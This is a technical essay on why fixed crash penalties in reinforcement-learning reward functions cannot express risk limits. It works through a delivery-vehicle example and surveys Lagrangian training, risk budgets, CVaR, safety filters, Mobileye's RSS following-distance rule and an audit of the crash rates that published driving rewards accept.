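Suppose the owner's limit applies to each trip, and fog raises the slow route's crash rate to 2 in 10,000. The fast route's crash rate is even higher. With a penalty of 10,000, the slow route has an expected return of 8 − 2 = 6, so the vehicle drives at twice the permitted crash rate, as it did on ice when the penalty was too low. A limit would have stopped the trip regardless of its value.

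A penalty above 40,000 would keep the vehicle parked in this fog, and any penalty up to 800,000 would still let it take the slow route in clear weather. However, no single penalty works for every trip, because the crash probability at which the vehicle is indifferent between driving and parking is the trip's reward divided by the penalty $C$. Suppose an urgent medical delivery is worth 24. To keep the vehicle parked in the fog, the penalty must exceed 24/0.0002 = 120,000. Now suppose a light load is worth 4, and drizzle has raised the crash rate to 5 in 100,000, which is within the limit. To allow that trip, the penalty must be below 4/0.00005 = 80,000.

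The designer could set the penalty for a crash to 10,000 times the trip's reward. Driving then beats parking exactly when the crash rate is below 1 in 10,000. But this penalty ranks some permitted routes wrongly. A third route might have a reward of 10 and a crash rate of 9 in 100,000. The owner prefers it to the slow route because it has a higher reward and is within the limit. The scaled penalty ranks it lower, with an expected return of 10 − 9 = 1, compared with 7.2 for the slow route.

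No choice of numbers will fix this. If an option has crash probability $p$, and the reward function gives $x$ for a safe trip and $y$ for a crash, its expected return is

$$(1-p)\,x + p\,y,$$

which is a straight line in $p$. Under the owner's rule, the option keeps its full value until $p$ reaches 1 in 10,000 and then becomes unacceptable. A straight line cannot have a cliff in it.

One good reply is that the owner's limit may be an average over the year. If 1 trip in 10 is foggy, a vehicle that always takes the slow route crashes about 3 times in 100,000 trips, well within the limit, and there is no reason to stop it in fog. A single penalty even has an advantage here, because it allows risk where the reward for it is greatest. But the penalty is right only for the weather the designer assumed. If nearly half the trips are foggy, the same vehicle with the same penalty exceeds the yearly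 limit too.

The other reply is to penalise the vehicle for deciding to take a risk, rather than for crashing. If the vehicle estimates its crash probability before leaving and the estimate is part of the state, the reward function can subtract 1,000 for setting out whenever the estimate is above 1 in 10,000. This reward is fixed, and its penalty jumps from 0 to 1,000 at the threshold. It works only as well as the estimate, so the difficulty becomes predicting crashes rather than choosing a penalty.

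Both replies depend on knowledge of the environment. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) prove in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that this dependence is general. Given a task and a fully known environment with finitely many states, their algorithms efficiently find a suitable reward function or report that none exists. The algorithms can also search for one reward function that suits a list of environments, but a task may have a suitable reward function in each environment and none that works in all of them. Clear and foggy weather count as separate environments if the vehicle's sensors do not register fog.

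Abel and colleagues randomly generated tasks in very small environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, some tasks had no suitable reward function. Inexpressible tasks therefore also occur outside specially built examples. Because real risk constraints are not random, the experiment does not show how common inexpressible tasks are among them.

Skalse and Abate find the same dependence in rules about what a system could do, rather than what it does. For example, a drone might be required always to be *able* to return to base. Whether it can return from a given position depends on the wind and the battery. In any one known environment, some fixed reward expresses the rule, but the designer has to work out every state from which the drone can return. No single reward expresses such a rule in all environments, except in trivial cases. Yet these rules are most useful when the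 environment is uncertain, for example when it may be more dangerous than the simulator used for training.

### When the whole trip matters

A passenger may forgive one hard braking but not two. Suppose a short trip has two junctions, and the designer wants to subtract nothing for one hard braking and 100 for two. If the reward function subtracts $x$ for braking hard at the first junction and $y$ at the second, then

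$$x = 0, \qquad y = 0, \qquad x + y = 100,$$

which is impossible. The best behaviour is also out of reach for a policy that responds only to the vehicle's position. The vehicle should take the second junction briskly if it has not yet braked hard, and gently if it has.

Attitudes to risk often have this form. Most people prefer a guaranteed 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble averages 5.5. Economists represent this caution with a concave utility function, in which each additional unit of return adds less utility than the one before. A designer might try to encode it in a new reward function whose return is a concave function of the original return.

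Skalse and Abate prove that replacing one reward function with another cannot make an agent risk-averse about the original return when the discount factor is at least 0.5, as it almost always is in practice. If two reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories (sequences of states and actions) in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Switching between them therefore does not change the agent's attitude to risk. The result rules out all the standard risk-averse utilities: exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic.

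The proof treats the return as a weighted sum of how often each state-action pair occurs, with later occurrences counting for less. Take trajectories made up of two pairs, such as cruising on a motorway and braking on it. If the discount factor is at least 0.5, choosing which steps are cruising can give cruising any share of the total weight, much as a string of binary digits can represent any number between 0 and 1. These trajectories therefore fill the straight line between "always cruise" and "always brake". The same is true for any two state-action pairs. If two weighted sums rank all the points on these lines in the same order, they must be the same sum, apart from scale and a constant.

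"All conceivable trajectories" includes many that are physically impossible. If the environment is shaped like a tree, so that each state can be reached in only one way, the new return can be any function of the old one. Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would fail in a different environment. But the exception suggests that designers of other systems could add a record of past events to the state. Each state would then show everything that has happened so far, as it does in a tree.

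### What a running record can recover

This remedy, called state augmentation, adds a running record, such as harm so far, to the inputs of the policy and the reward function. The two junctions need only one extra bit, which records whether the vehicle has already braked hard. The reward function subtracts 100 for hard braking only if that bit is set. If the passenger's rule is an absolute ban on a second hard braking, the record turns it into a ban on entering a particular state. A large enough finite penalty can enforce that ban as long as the system can always avoid the state.

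Bowling and colleagues give the general recipe. Let $u(h)$ be the utility of everything that has happened up to now, and let the reward for the next step $t$ be the change that it makes:

$$r(t; h) = u(h \cdot t) - u(h),$$

where $h \cdot t$ is the history with the new step added. Over a run, these changes add up to the utility of the whole. A complete history would be far too large to learn from, but a short summary is often enough.

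| Goal | Record to add | Can a fixed reward then express it? |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract nothing for one hard braking, 100 for two | Whether the vehicle has braked hard | Yes |
| Always move in the same direction | Direction of the first move | Yes |
| Exponential, power, logarithmic or quadratic utility of the return | Return so far and time elapsed | Yes |
| Lowest possible CVaR of the total loss | Loss so far | Yes, for the right threshold $s$ |
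| At most 1 crash in 10,000 trips | No record of the trip is enough | Not in general |

The rule about always moving in the same direction comes from Abel and colleagues. No reward can express it on a grid where the state is only the current position, because any reward that makes "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right" all optimal makes zigzagging optimal too.

A fixed reward can partly express conditional value at risk (CVaR). With a fixed threshold $s$ for where the worst share of cases begins, CVaR is the average of a function of the total loss. But the right threshold depends on the policy, so an algorithm has to search for it separately. An owner who wants to keep CVaR below a ceiling, rather than just minimise it, also has to enforce that limit.

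The crash limit is different because it concerns the share of all possible trips that end in a crash, and a record contains only what happened on one trip. The owner could replace the limit with a rule about recorded events, such as parking the whole fleet after the tenth crash of the year. That rule is not equivalent to the original limit, but a fixed reward with a crash counter can express it.

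### Which axioms a limit breaks

The five axioms that Bowling and colleagues identified as the conditions for the reward hypothesis explain why a record helps with some goals and not others:

- **Completeness:** for any two distributions over outcomes, the person prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** the preferences never go round in a circle.
- **Independence:** mixing both alternatives with the same third possibility, in the same proportion, does not change which is better.
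- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal γ-indifference:** putting the same step in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a discount factor, which can depend on that step but not on the futures.

The first four axioms guarantee that the goal has a utility function over whole histories, and the fifth lets the designer split that utility into rewards for each step. The braking rule and the risk-averse utilities violate only the fifth, so a reward can express them if the state includes a record of what has happened. Bowling and colleagues show that constrained problems can also violate independence and continuity, which adding memory does not fix.

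The owner's preferences about the delivery vehicle violate independence. He prefers the slow route to the fast one because the fast route exceeds his risk limit. Now suppose the vehicle rolls a twenty-sided die each morning and goes out only on a 20. The fast route's crash probability is now 5 in 100,000 per day, which is within the limit, and its expected reward is 0.5, compared with 0.4 for the slow route, so the owner now prefers the fast route. Yet on a morning when the die shows 20, the vehicle faces the same roads and dangers as it did without the die. The reversal makes sense if the owner is managing a yearly total, because mornings when the vehicle stays in use none of his allowance, but not if the limit is there to protect whoever is on the road that morning.

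It breaks continuity too. The mixture with 1 fast trip in 11 is better than the slow route, and the slow route is better than the fast one. But the mixture is already at the limit, so adding even a tiny chance of another fast trip makes it unacceptable. No blend of the mixture and the fast route is exactly as good as the slow route. (Bowling and colleagues' own example of this contains a slip, since the outcome that they call infeasible meets the limit in their table.)

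They are too optimistic about another kind of goal, which subtracts a penalty for the variance of the return. No utility function over histories can represent this goal in general, because variance penalties violate independence. In their example, the system receives 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between a further 0 and 1. With a heavy enough variance penalty, it should choose the opposite of what it received, so that the total is always 1. They attribute the difficulty to the fifth axiom and point out that adding the first result to the state overcomes it, which is true in this example. To see how independence fails, suppose the penalty is 4 times the variance. A certain 1 is better than a certain 0. If a coin toss replaces each with 0 half the time, the preference reverses, because the first becomes a gamble with a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, which scores −0.5, while the second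 still scores 0.

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) questions how much we should conclude from these conditions. The axioms apply to preferences over outcomes, and a further assumption connects them to preferences over policies. The paper leaves alternative assumptions to future work. It also treats expressive power as only one of the questions to ask about a way of writing goals, and notes that much of the history of rewards has had more to do with computational convenience.

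Another recent approach replaces the single number with a list. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) drop the continuity axiom and obtain rewards that are lists of numbers in order of priority, where a later number matters only if the earlier ones tie. They find that optimal policies under these rewards keep many of the convenient properties they have under ordinary rewards, which are lost in constrained problems. This approach suits an owner who wants the lowest possible risk and then the highest reward. It does not suit the owner of the delivery vehicle, who accepts risk up to a limit, because a strict order of priorities cannot express that limit. The vehicle stays parked if crash probability comes first, since even the slow route carries some risk, and takes the fast route if reward comes first.

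## What can be used instead of a fixed penalty?

Other methods work from the owner's limit of 1 crash in 10,000 trips, which a fixed crash penalty doesn't include. A designer can adjust the penalty while the vehicle learns, have the vehicle track how much harm it is still allowed, train it on its worst outcomes, or make a separate component responsible for safety.

### Adjusting the penalty during training

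Lagrangian training alternates between two steps. The learner first improves its policy under the current penalty. It then measures the policy's cost and moves the penalty:

$$\lambda_{k+1} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda_k + \eta\,(J_c(\pi_k) - d)\big).$$

Here $\lambda_k$ is the Lagrange multiplier, the penalty per unit of cost in round $k$. $J_c(\pi_k)$ is the expected cost of the current policy, $d$ is the limit on that cost, and the step size $\eta$ sets how fast the penalty changes. The penalty rises while the cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

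Suppose the delivery vehicle knows the crash rates, always picks the best route for the current penalty, and uses a step size of 100,000. The penalty starts at zero, so the vehicle takes the fast route, which exceeds the limit by 9 crashes in 10,000 trips, and the penalty rises by 90 a round. After 23 rounds it reaches 2,070, above the break-even point of about 2,020 between the two routes, and the vehicle switches to the slow route. This route is under the limit by 9 crashes in 100,000 trips, so the penalty falls by 9 a round. Six rounds later it is 2,016, and the vehicle goes back to the fast route. From then on, the vehicle alternates between one round on the fast route and ten on the slow one.

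Taking the fast route in one round out of 11 is the best mixture that keeps the long-run average crash rate within the owner's limit. But each round's policy takes the same route on every trip. If the designer stops training at a random moment and installs the latest policy, there is a 1 in 11 chance that the vehicle will always take the fast route, at ten times the permitted crash rate. To reproduce the mixture after training, the designer has to save the policies from many rounds and draw one at random before each trip.

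Another problem is that the penalty is too small for the first 23 rounds. If each round consists of 10,000 real trips, the vehicle crashes about 230 times in those rounds. In a simulator these crashes do no damage. A step size ten times larger would cut the 23 rounds to 3, but the penalty would swing by 900 instead of 90. The larger swings are harmless when there are only two routes, but a robot that can choose any speed will move too slowly when the penalty is too high and too fast when it is too low.

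Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, propose a remedy for this lag. Whenever the current policy breaks the limit, their algorithm temporarily uses a larger penalty,

$$\lambda + \alpha\,\frac{\max(g, 0)}{\lVert \nabla g \rVert^2},$$

where $g$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit and $\nabla g$ measures how sharply the cost responds to small changes in the policy. The setting $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the excess that the algorithm tries to remove in one step. If the cost responds sharply, a small correction is enough and a large one would overshoot. If the cost barely responds, the correction has to be larger. The extra term disappears once the policy is within the limit, so it doesn't change which policies solve the original problem.

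CSPO was compared with 11 other algorithms on nine tasks from Safety Gymnasium, in which simulated robots receive reward for moving or reaching goals and incur a cost for speeding or entering hazards. The limit was an average cost of 25 per episode. At the end of training, CSPO's average was within the limit on all nine tasks. The standard Lagrangian version of PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, exceeded the limit on four, and its highest average was 30.5. However, on HalfCheetah, a task with a running two-legged robot, four of the other algorithms met the limit and had higher returns than CSPO. The best of them had a return of 2,871, compared with 2,008 for CSPO.

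These results provide little evidence about safety early in training, because the measure of how often each algorithm broke the limit leaves out the first 30% of the run. Belouadah and colleagues also warn that the estimate of $\nabla g$ becomes noisy when costs are sparse. Crashes that happen once in 10,000 trips would be a very sparse cost.

### Should constraints replace fixed penalties?

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025) argue in *Position* that fixed penalties are the wrong default throughout deep learning whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. One reason is that sometimes no fixed penalty leads to the right solution, as with the owner's mixture of routes. Another is the effort of finding a suitable penalty when one exists.

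In one experiment, researchers trained a small classifier that had to give one class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 fixed penalties spread over six orders of magnitude. The 14 smallest left the average between about 50% and 54%, and the six largest pushed it to 75% or more. They then used the same 20 numbers as step sizes for Lagrangian training, which adjusts the penalty's multiplier during training, and 15 of them brought the average to 70%. The classifier's accuracy was then 84%, compared with 74% for the fixed penalty that came closest to the target. The researchers acknowledge that a finer search might have found a good fixed penalty between 1 and 2.15. But each penalty tried requires a complete training run, while updating the multiplier added only about 5% to the running time.

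Their third reason concerns honesty, because a change to a risk limit is easier to recognize than a change to a penalty. If a team raises the delivery vehicle's crash limit from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, everyone can see what has changed. Lowering the crash penalty from 80,000 to 8,000 moves the indifference point for a trip worth 8 by the same amount, but it looks like routine tuning.

Ramirez and colleagues list five counterarguments. They largely accept the first, that a penalty better describes something with no sharp threshold, such as jerky movement. The second is that fixed penalties are convenient, and they reply that Lagrangian training can use most of the same software. The third is that fixed penalties often work well enough, and they reply that an acceptable compromise is not the same as meeting a requirement.

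The fourth is that constrained training can be hard to get working. Their own example of a problem that fixed penalties can't solve is minimising $\cos x$ while keeping $\sin x$ below a limit, for $x$ between 0 and $\pi/2$. The basic Lagrangian updates fail on it too. They solved it only with a controller that reacts to both current and accumulated violations, with enough damping. They reply that such difficulties call for better algorithms, since the penalised problem is just as noisy. That is a reasonable aim for research, but engineers have to choose among existing algorithms, and two of these were far less safe than a high fixed penalty in Yun and colleagues' tests.

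The last objection is that a system can meet a limit in training and break it in use. Ramirez and colleagues correctly answer that penalties have the same weakness, but this doesn't remove it from either method.

The point about accountability is the most persuasive, but it does not depend on the training algorithm. A team can publish a limit, train with a fixed penalty, and test the finished system against the limit. The published limit and the test protect the owner.

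### A running budget of harm

If only the average total is limited, individual runs can still exceed the limit. Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) show this in *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* with a machine that can repeatedly either collect 1 and continue, or stop, and whose total should not exceed 1. With little discounting, the machine can meet the average limit by tossing a coin at every step to decide which to do. Half the runs then end with 0, a quarter with 1, and a quarter with more than 1. If the machine can see its total so far, it can stay within the limit in every run by collecting 1 and then stopping.

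This is state augmentation applied to harm. The designer gives the system a budget, subtracts each cost as it occurs, and lets the policy see what remains. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, use the record to pursue limits that hold with probability one, and not just on average. If $b_t$ is the budget left at step $t$, the new reward is

$$\tilde r_t = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{if } b_{t+1} \ge 0,\\ -n & \text{if } b_{t+1} < 0,\end{cases}$$

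where $n$ is a very large number. Any standard learning algorithm can use this reward. Because the remaining budget is an input to the policy, one policy can also serve for several different limits.

The drawback is that a robot that exceeds its budget by 1 gets the same reward as one that exceeds it by 1,000. A learner therefore cannot tell that the larger overrun is worse, and a robot that has already exceeded its budget has no incentive to limit further damage.

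Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, make the penalty proportional to the harm. A run with total reward $R$ and total cost $D$ is worth

$$R \ \text{ if } D \le d, \qquad R - \lambda D \ \text{ if } D > d.$$

The reward function subtracts no penalty until the running total of cost exceeds the limit $d$. At that step it subtracts $\lambda$ times the total so far, and afterwards it subtracts $\lambda$ times each new cost. Lagrangian training, by contrast, penalises cost on every run, including runs well within the limit.

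The paper proves that when $\lambda$ is above a certain threshold, the best policy for the new reward keeps the expected cost within the limit. The threshold can be infinite, though, if some policy's cost equals the limit on every run. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the resulting policy earns the most reward possible within the limit. In the paper's example, two paths earn 8 at a cost of 5, a third earns 3 at a cost of 3, and the limit is 4. Every path must have at least a 10% probability. An ordinary Lagrangian penalty has to reach 2.6 before the learner prefers the third path, while the new reward's penalty has to reach only 1.1. With either penalty, the learner then takes that path 80% of the time, for an expected reward of 4. If the limit applies to the average, however, taking the third path half the time gives an average cost of exactly 4 and an expected reward of 5.5.

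Moghimi and Ávila Pires make two further criticisms. Penalizing the whole history of costs in a single step creates a sudden jump that a neural network has to approximate. And because reward and penalty are combined in one number, changing the penalty makes all the learner's estimates out of date. Their method, utility-constrained policies (UCP), keeps reward and penalty separate. It learns the whole distribution of future costs, not just the average, and applies a Lagrange multiplier to the expected excess over the budget, $\mathbb{E}[\max(D - b, 0)]$. The budget $b$ varies at random during training, so the user can choose it afterwards.

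They tested several versions of the agent on a task in which a simulated car drives to goals among hazards, with a budget of 25:

| Agent | Return | Average cost | Episodes over budget | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lagrangian, no running record | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |
| Running record, limit on average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| Running record, limit on excess cost | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
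| UCP (the same, trained on many budgets) | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |

The plain Lagrangian agent keeps its average cost well below the limit but exceeds the budget in more than a quarter of episodes. Adding the running record makes no real difference unless the constraint also changes from average cost to excess cost. With both changes, an agent trained for this one budget exceeds it in fewer than 1 in 100 episodes, but its return is 18% lower. Formally, the constraint on excess cost forbids ever exceeding the budget, so UCP's 9.4% means it did not solve the problem exactly. The training procedure allows a small tolerance, partly because a constraint with no slack is hard to optimise.

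Comparisons between papers are less informative. The plain Lagrangian agent's return of 36.7 is already well above 29.1, the best earlier result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires cite for a budget of 25. Much of the improvement therefore comes from the underlying learning algorithm rather than how it handles risk.

Budgets suit harm that builds up, such as jolts to fragile cargo. If the cargo can withstand 25 jolts, the vehicle can slow down after 20. Budgets do little to enforce the owner's crash limit, because the crash count stays at zero until a crash happens and so gives no warning. If the crash budget is zero and the penalty is large enough, the vehicle stays parked.

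### Training on the worst outcomes

When a single event does most of the damage, a designer can limit the average of the worst cases, the conditional value at risk (CVaR). A typical algorithm for reducing it works as follows:

1. Run the current policy many times and record the total loss of each run.
2. Find the threshold $s$ that separates the worst share $\alpha$ of runs from the rest.
3. Change the policy to reduce the average loss above $s$, learning only from runs in the worst share.
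4. Repeat, because a new policy has a different set of worst runs.

The policy also needs a record of the loss so far. To hold CVaR below a ceiling, the designer can add a Lagrange multiplier and adjust it in the usual way.

Step 3 uses very little of the data. If the worst share is 5%, the algorithm learns from 1 run in 20. A share of 0.1% is more relevant for the delivery vehicle, and the algorithm then learns from 1 trip in 1,000. At $50,000 a crash, the average loss over the worst 0.1% of trips on the slow route is $500. If the designer estimates this average from 10,000 simulated trips, the worst share contains only ten trips. Nine times out of ten, none of them includes a crash and the estimate is zero. Most of the other times, there is one crash and the estimate is $5,000. An estimate within about 10% of the true value would take around 100 crashes, and so about 10 million trips. Rare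 accidents cause the same difficulty for penalties.

Designers can reduce the number of runs by making assumptions. For example, if they know how common icy roads are, they can simulate them more often than they occur and give those trips less weight afterwards. Moghimi and Ávila Pires also point to an algorithm based on extreme value theory, which uses the largest losses observed so far to estimate the chance of larger ones. The accuracy of its estimates depends on whether the unseen losses follow the same pattern.

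A limit on expected excess is easier to work with, and Jiang and colleagues use the name CVaR for it, although it is a different quantity. The two are related. For any budget $d$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(D) \ \le\ d + \frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(D-d,\,0)]}{\alpha}.$$

This bound follows from the definition of CVaR as a minimum over thresholds, since $d$ is one of those thresholds. It allows a fairer comparison of the agents in the table. The plain Lagrangian agent's worst 29.2% of episodes have an average cost of 48.1. UCP's expected excess is 9.4% of 6.4, or about 0.6, so its worst 29.2% have an average cost of at most 25 + 0.6/0.292, or about 27. Keeping the excess small therefore also controls the tail. But because the excess is divided by $\alpha$, the bound is much weaker for very small shares of episodes, which are the ones that matter for crashes.

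### Checking actions before the system carries them out

A safety filter is a component, separate from the policy, that checks each action the policy proposes. It passes on safe actions and replaces unsafe ones, usually with the closest safe action. The policy's reward can then describe the task alone, with no penalty for harm.

Most filters need equations for how the machine moves. Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, instead learn the filter from experience. A neural network estimates $Q(s,a)$, the worst harm that will follow if the system takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then does everything it can to avoid harm. Positive values mean that a violation is coming. The estimate satisfies

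$$Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\},$$

where $h(s)$ is the harm in the current state and $s'$ is the next state. In words, the worst harm is either happening now or is the least that the system can manage from the next step on. A second network learns to change each proposed action as little as possible while keeping $Q$ at or below zero.

When no action is safe, the usual rule of choosing the closest safe action cannot be applied, so FAITH moves towards the action with the least predicted harm. In one test, the researchers pushed a simulated humanoid robot with 29 joints towards an area representing a person. After a hard push, the robot gave up its balance and fell away from the area.

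On a task where the robot only had to walk while avoiding such areas, FAITH kept it out of them in 99.95% of 4,096 runs, compared with 80.4% without a filter, and preserved 97% of the unfiltered return. A simpler filter, which treats the robot as a single moving point with a safety margin, also reached 99.95% but with a lower return. At a less cautious setting, it reached 99.71% with almost the same return as FAITH. In a separate test with a simulated car, FAITH had no violations, while versions of the penalty, Lagrangian and other approaches all had some.

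A success rate of 99.95% means about two failures in 4,096 runs, which is five times the delivery owner's limit, and that rate is not formally guaranteed. Zhang and colleagues show that training a policy through a perfect filter gives the best safe policy, but a learned filter is an approximation.

The filter also contains a fixed penalty. Its network minimises the change to the proposed action plus a fixed weight times the predicted harm. When Zhang and colleagues halved this weight on a simple braking task, the share of safe runs fell only from 100% to 99.99%, but at a quarter of the original weight it fell to 0.01%. This penalty is easier to set than a crash penalty in the reward, because it is weighed only against changes to the proposed action, not against everything the system can earn. A designer can make it very large without teaching the policy to avoid the task, although the policy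 does need to train with the filter in place. In the car task, a policy trained without the filter earned less than half as much once the filter was on.

### Mobileye's rules for following distance

In their 2016 paper on rare accidents, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proposed splitting a driverless car's decisions between a learned policy and a planner that does not learn. The policy outputs "desires", such as a target speed, a position in the lane, and which other cars to give way to. The planner then finds a path that fits these desires as well as it can without breaking hard constraints.

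The constraints need exact content. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, supply it with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules from the company Mobileye. The best known rule gives the minimum distance to the car ahead:

$$d_{\min} = \max\Big\{0,\ v\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{u^2}{2B}\Big\}.$$

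The following car has speed $v$ and the car ahead has speed $u$. The rule assumes the worst case, in which the car ahead brakes as hard as it can, at rate $B$. The following car keeps accelerating at its maximum rate $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, then brakes at a rate of at least $b$. The first two terms are the distance the following car covers before it reacts, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the stopping distance of the car ahead.

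Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h). With a reaction time of 1 second, acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of at least 4 m/s² by the following car and at most 8 m/s² by the car ahead, the minimum distance is

$$20 + 1 + 60.5 - 25 = 56.5 \text{ metres}.$$

If the gap becomes shorter than this, the following car must brake, whatever its learned policy would like to do.

*Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as rules that would lead to zero accidents if every car followed them. Part of this claim has a formal proof. The researchers behind *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) wrote the rules for cars travelling along a lane as a mathematical model and used a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof, to show that the modelled cars never collide. The proof applies to real cars only as far as the assumed numbers do, and these make a large difference:

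| Change to the example | Minimum distance |
|---|---|
| None | 56.5 m |
| Reaction time of 0.5 seconds | 40.4 m |
| Following car brakes at 6 m/s² or more | 36.3 m |
| Car ahead can brake at 10 m/s² | 61.5 m |
| Car ahead is really travelling at 15 m/s | 67.4 m |

The last row shows a perception error. If the sensors report 20 metres per second for a car that is doing 15, the vehicle will follow about 11 metres too closely while still obeying the rule. Ice causes a similar error. If the following car can brake at only 2 m/s² and the car ahead, on winter tyres, can brake at 4 m/s², the safe distance is 92 metres. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022), an introduction to the logic of the rules, cites later work that calibrates the parameters against recordings of ordinary driving, and other work that extends the rules to uncertain perception.

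The choice of parameters implies a crash probability, although none appears in the formula. Suppose the car ahead makes an emergency stop on 1 trip in 100, and 1 in 200 of these stops is harder than 8 m/s². A delivery vehicle that always follows at exactly the minimum distance, and brakes no harder than the rule assumes, will then crash on about 1 trip in 20,000. That is within the owner's limit, but to work it out from the rule he would need data on how hard other people brake.

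The designer also can't simply choose the most cautious value for every parameter, because a car that allows for any conceivable braking leaves such long gaps that it can hardly merge or keep its place in dense traffic. *Algorithmic Ethics* calls the line that RSS draws between assertive and aggressive driving "fundamentally social", because it depends on what a particular society accepts. If a team shortens the assumed reaction time from 1 second to 0.5 because other drivers keep cutting in, without making the car react faster, it accepts more risk, just as it would by lowering a crash penalty.

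## What risk do published driving rewards actually accept?

Anyone with a published reward function can calculate the crash rate at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return. Knox, Allievi and colleagues did this for research on driverless cars in *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023). They gathered 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving, including every one they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten closely. Nine of the ten left out part of the reward function or the task, so the team asked their authors for the missing details.

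### From a reward function to a crash rate

The calculation compares three outcomes. The car can stay parked, reach its destination, or drive normally until it crashes halfway there. If a trip succeeds with probability $p$ and otherwise ends in the crash, driving and parking are equally good when

$$G_{\text{parked}} = p\,G_{\text{arrive}} + (1-p)\,G_{\text{crash}},$$

where each $G$ is the return for that outcome. Rearranging gives the number of completed trips per crash:

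$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \frac{G_{\text{parked}} - G_{\text{crash}}}{G_{\text{arrive}} - G_{\text{parked}}}.$$

A completed trip covers the whole route, of length $L$, and a trip with a crash covers half of it. The distance per crash at the indifference point is therefore

$$L\left(\frac{p}{1-p} + \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

Suppose a reward function gives 1 point per kilometre on a 10 km trip and subtracts 100 for a crash. Arriving is worth 10, crashing halfway is worth 5 − 100 = −95, and parking is worth 0. The indifference point between driving and parking is 95/10 = 9.5 completed trips per crash, or one crash per 100 km. Any car that crashes less often than that has a higher expected return from driving than from parking.

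When parking earns nothing and the reward is proportional to distance, the half trips cancel out, and the break-even distance per crash is the penalty divided by the reward per kilometre. Here the reward is 1 point per kilometre, so the distance in kilometres equals the penalty in points. A designer who wants no more than one crash per million kilometres therefore needs a penalty of a million points, on a trip that earns 10. The same ratio applies whenever the car can make more progress by taking a risk. With a penalty of 100, one extra crash cancels out the reward for 100 km of extra progress.

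### Nine reward functions compared

Collisions were impossible in one of the ten tasks, which left nine reward functions to score. The table gives rounded returns from Knox and colleagues' calculations.

| Task | Crash halfway | Parked | Arrive | Distance per crash at indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving through a crowd | −2,342 | −120 | −31 | 1.02 km |
| Junction with hidden traffic | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 | 0.11 km |
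| Roundabout | 602 | −50 | 1,225 | none |
| Town driving (CARLA) | 501 | 0 | 1,003 | none |
| Town driving (CIRL) | 16,900 | 0 | 36,000 | none |
| Town driving, separate motion planner | 175 | −3,711 | 550 | none |
| Town driving, preset target speeds | 599 | 25 | 1,200 | none |
| Motorway driving | 670 | 0 | 1,360 | none |
| Racing game | 532,980 | 0 | 1,065,960 | none |

In seven of the nine reward functions, a drive that is certain to end in a crash has a higher return than staying parked, so there is no indifference point. The CARLA row comes from the paper that introduced CARLA, an open simulator widely used in driving research. Its reward function gives 1 point per metre and subtracts 0.00002 for total damage to the car. Leaving the lane on the way into the collision subtracts another 2, so the crash cancels about two metres of progress. At 1 point per metre, a limit of one crash per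 million kilometres would require a penalty of a billion points.

Only the first two reward functions in the table rank the three outcomes correctly, and both tolerate very frequent crashes. Knox and colleagues estimated a crash rate for drunk teenage drivers by taking the police-reported rate for Americans aged 16 and 17, the age group that crashes most often per kilometre, and multiplying it by 37, an estimate of how much a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more raises the risk. None of the nine reward functions requires safer driving than that. The strictest, for driving through a crowd, makes driving worthwhile for a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers.

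That last comparison is harsher than it should be. The crowd-driving penalty is $1{,}000 \times (v^2 + 0.5)$, where $v$ is the speed at impact in metres per second, and the calculation puts the impact at 1.35 m/s, which is walking pace. Many bumps at that speed would never reach a police record. If the car hit something at 10 m/s and everything else stayed the same, the indifference point would be one crash per 45 km. The drunk teenager, on the audit's figures, manages roughly 2,000 km. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for this task, but its formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to its published result of 1.02 km.)

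The calculations also depend on the length of the route, which Knox and colleagues often had to guess, and they ignore discounting, although nearly all the papers used it. For the junction, applying the paper's discount factor of 0.99 per step would move the indifference point from about 110 metres to about 145. This would not substantially change the conclusion, and Knox and colleagues expect the same of other reasonable assumptions.

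One of the seven failures looks less robust than the others. In the task with a separate motion planner, most of the −3,711 return for staying parked is a penalty for not matching a target speed of 60 km/h, but the car sets its own target speed in that task. If it lowered the target almost to zero, the penalty would nearly vanish, and a bonus for keeping clear of other vehicles would raise the return for staying parked to about 2,290. The reward function would then fail in the opposite direction, because staying parked would earn a higher return than arriving.

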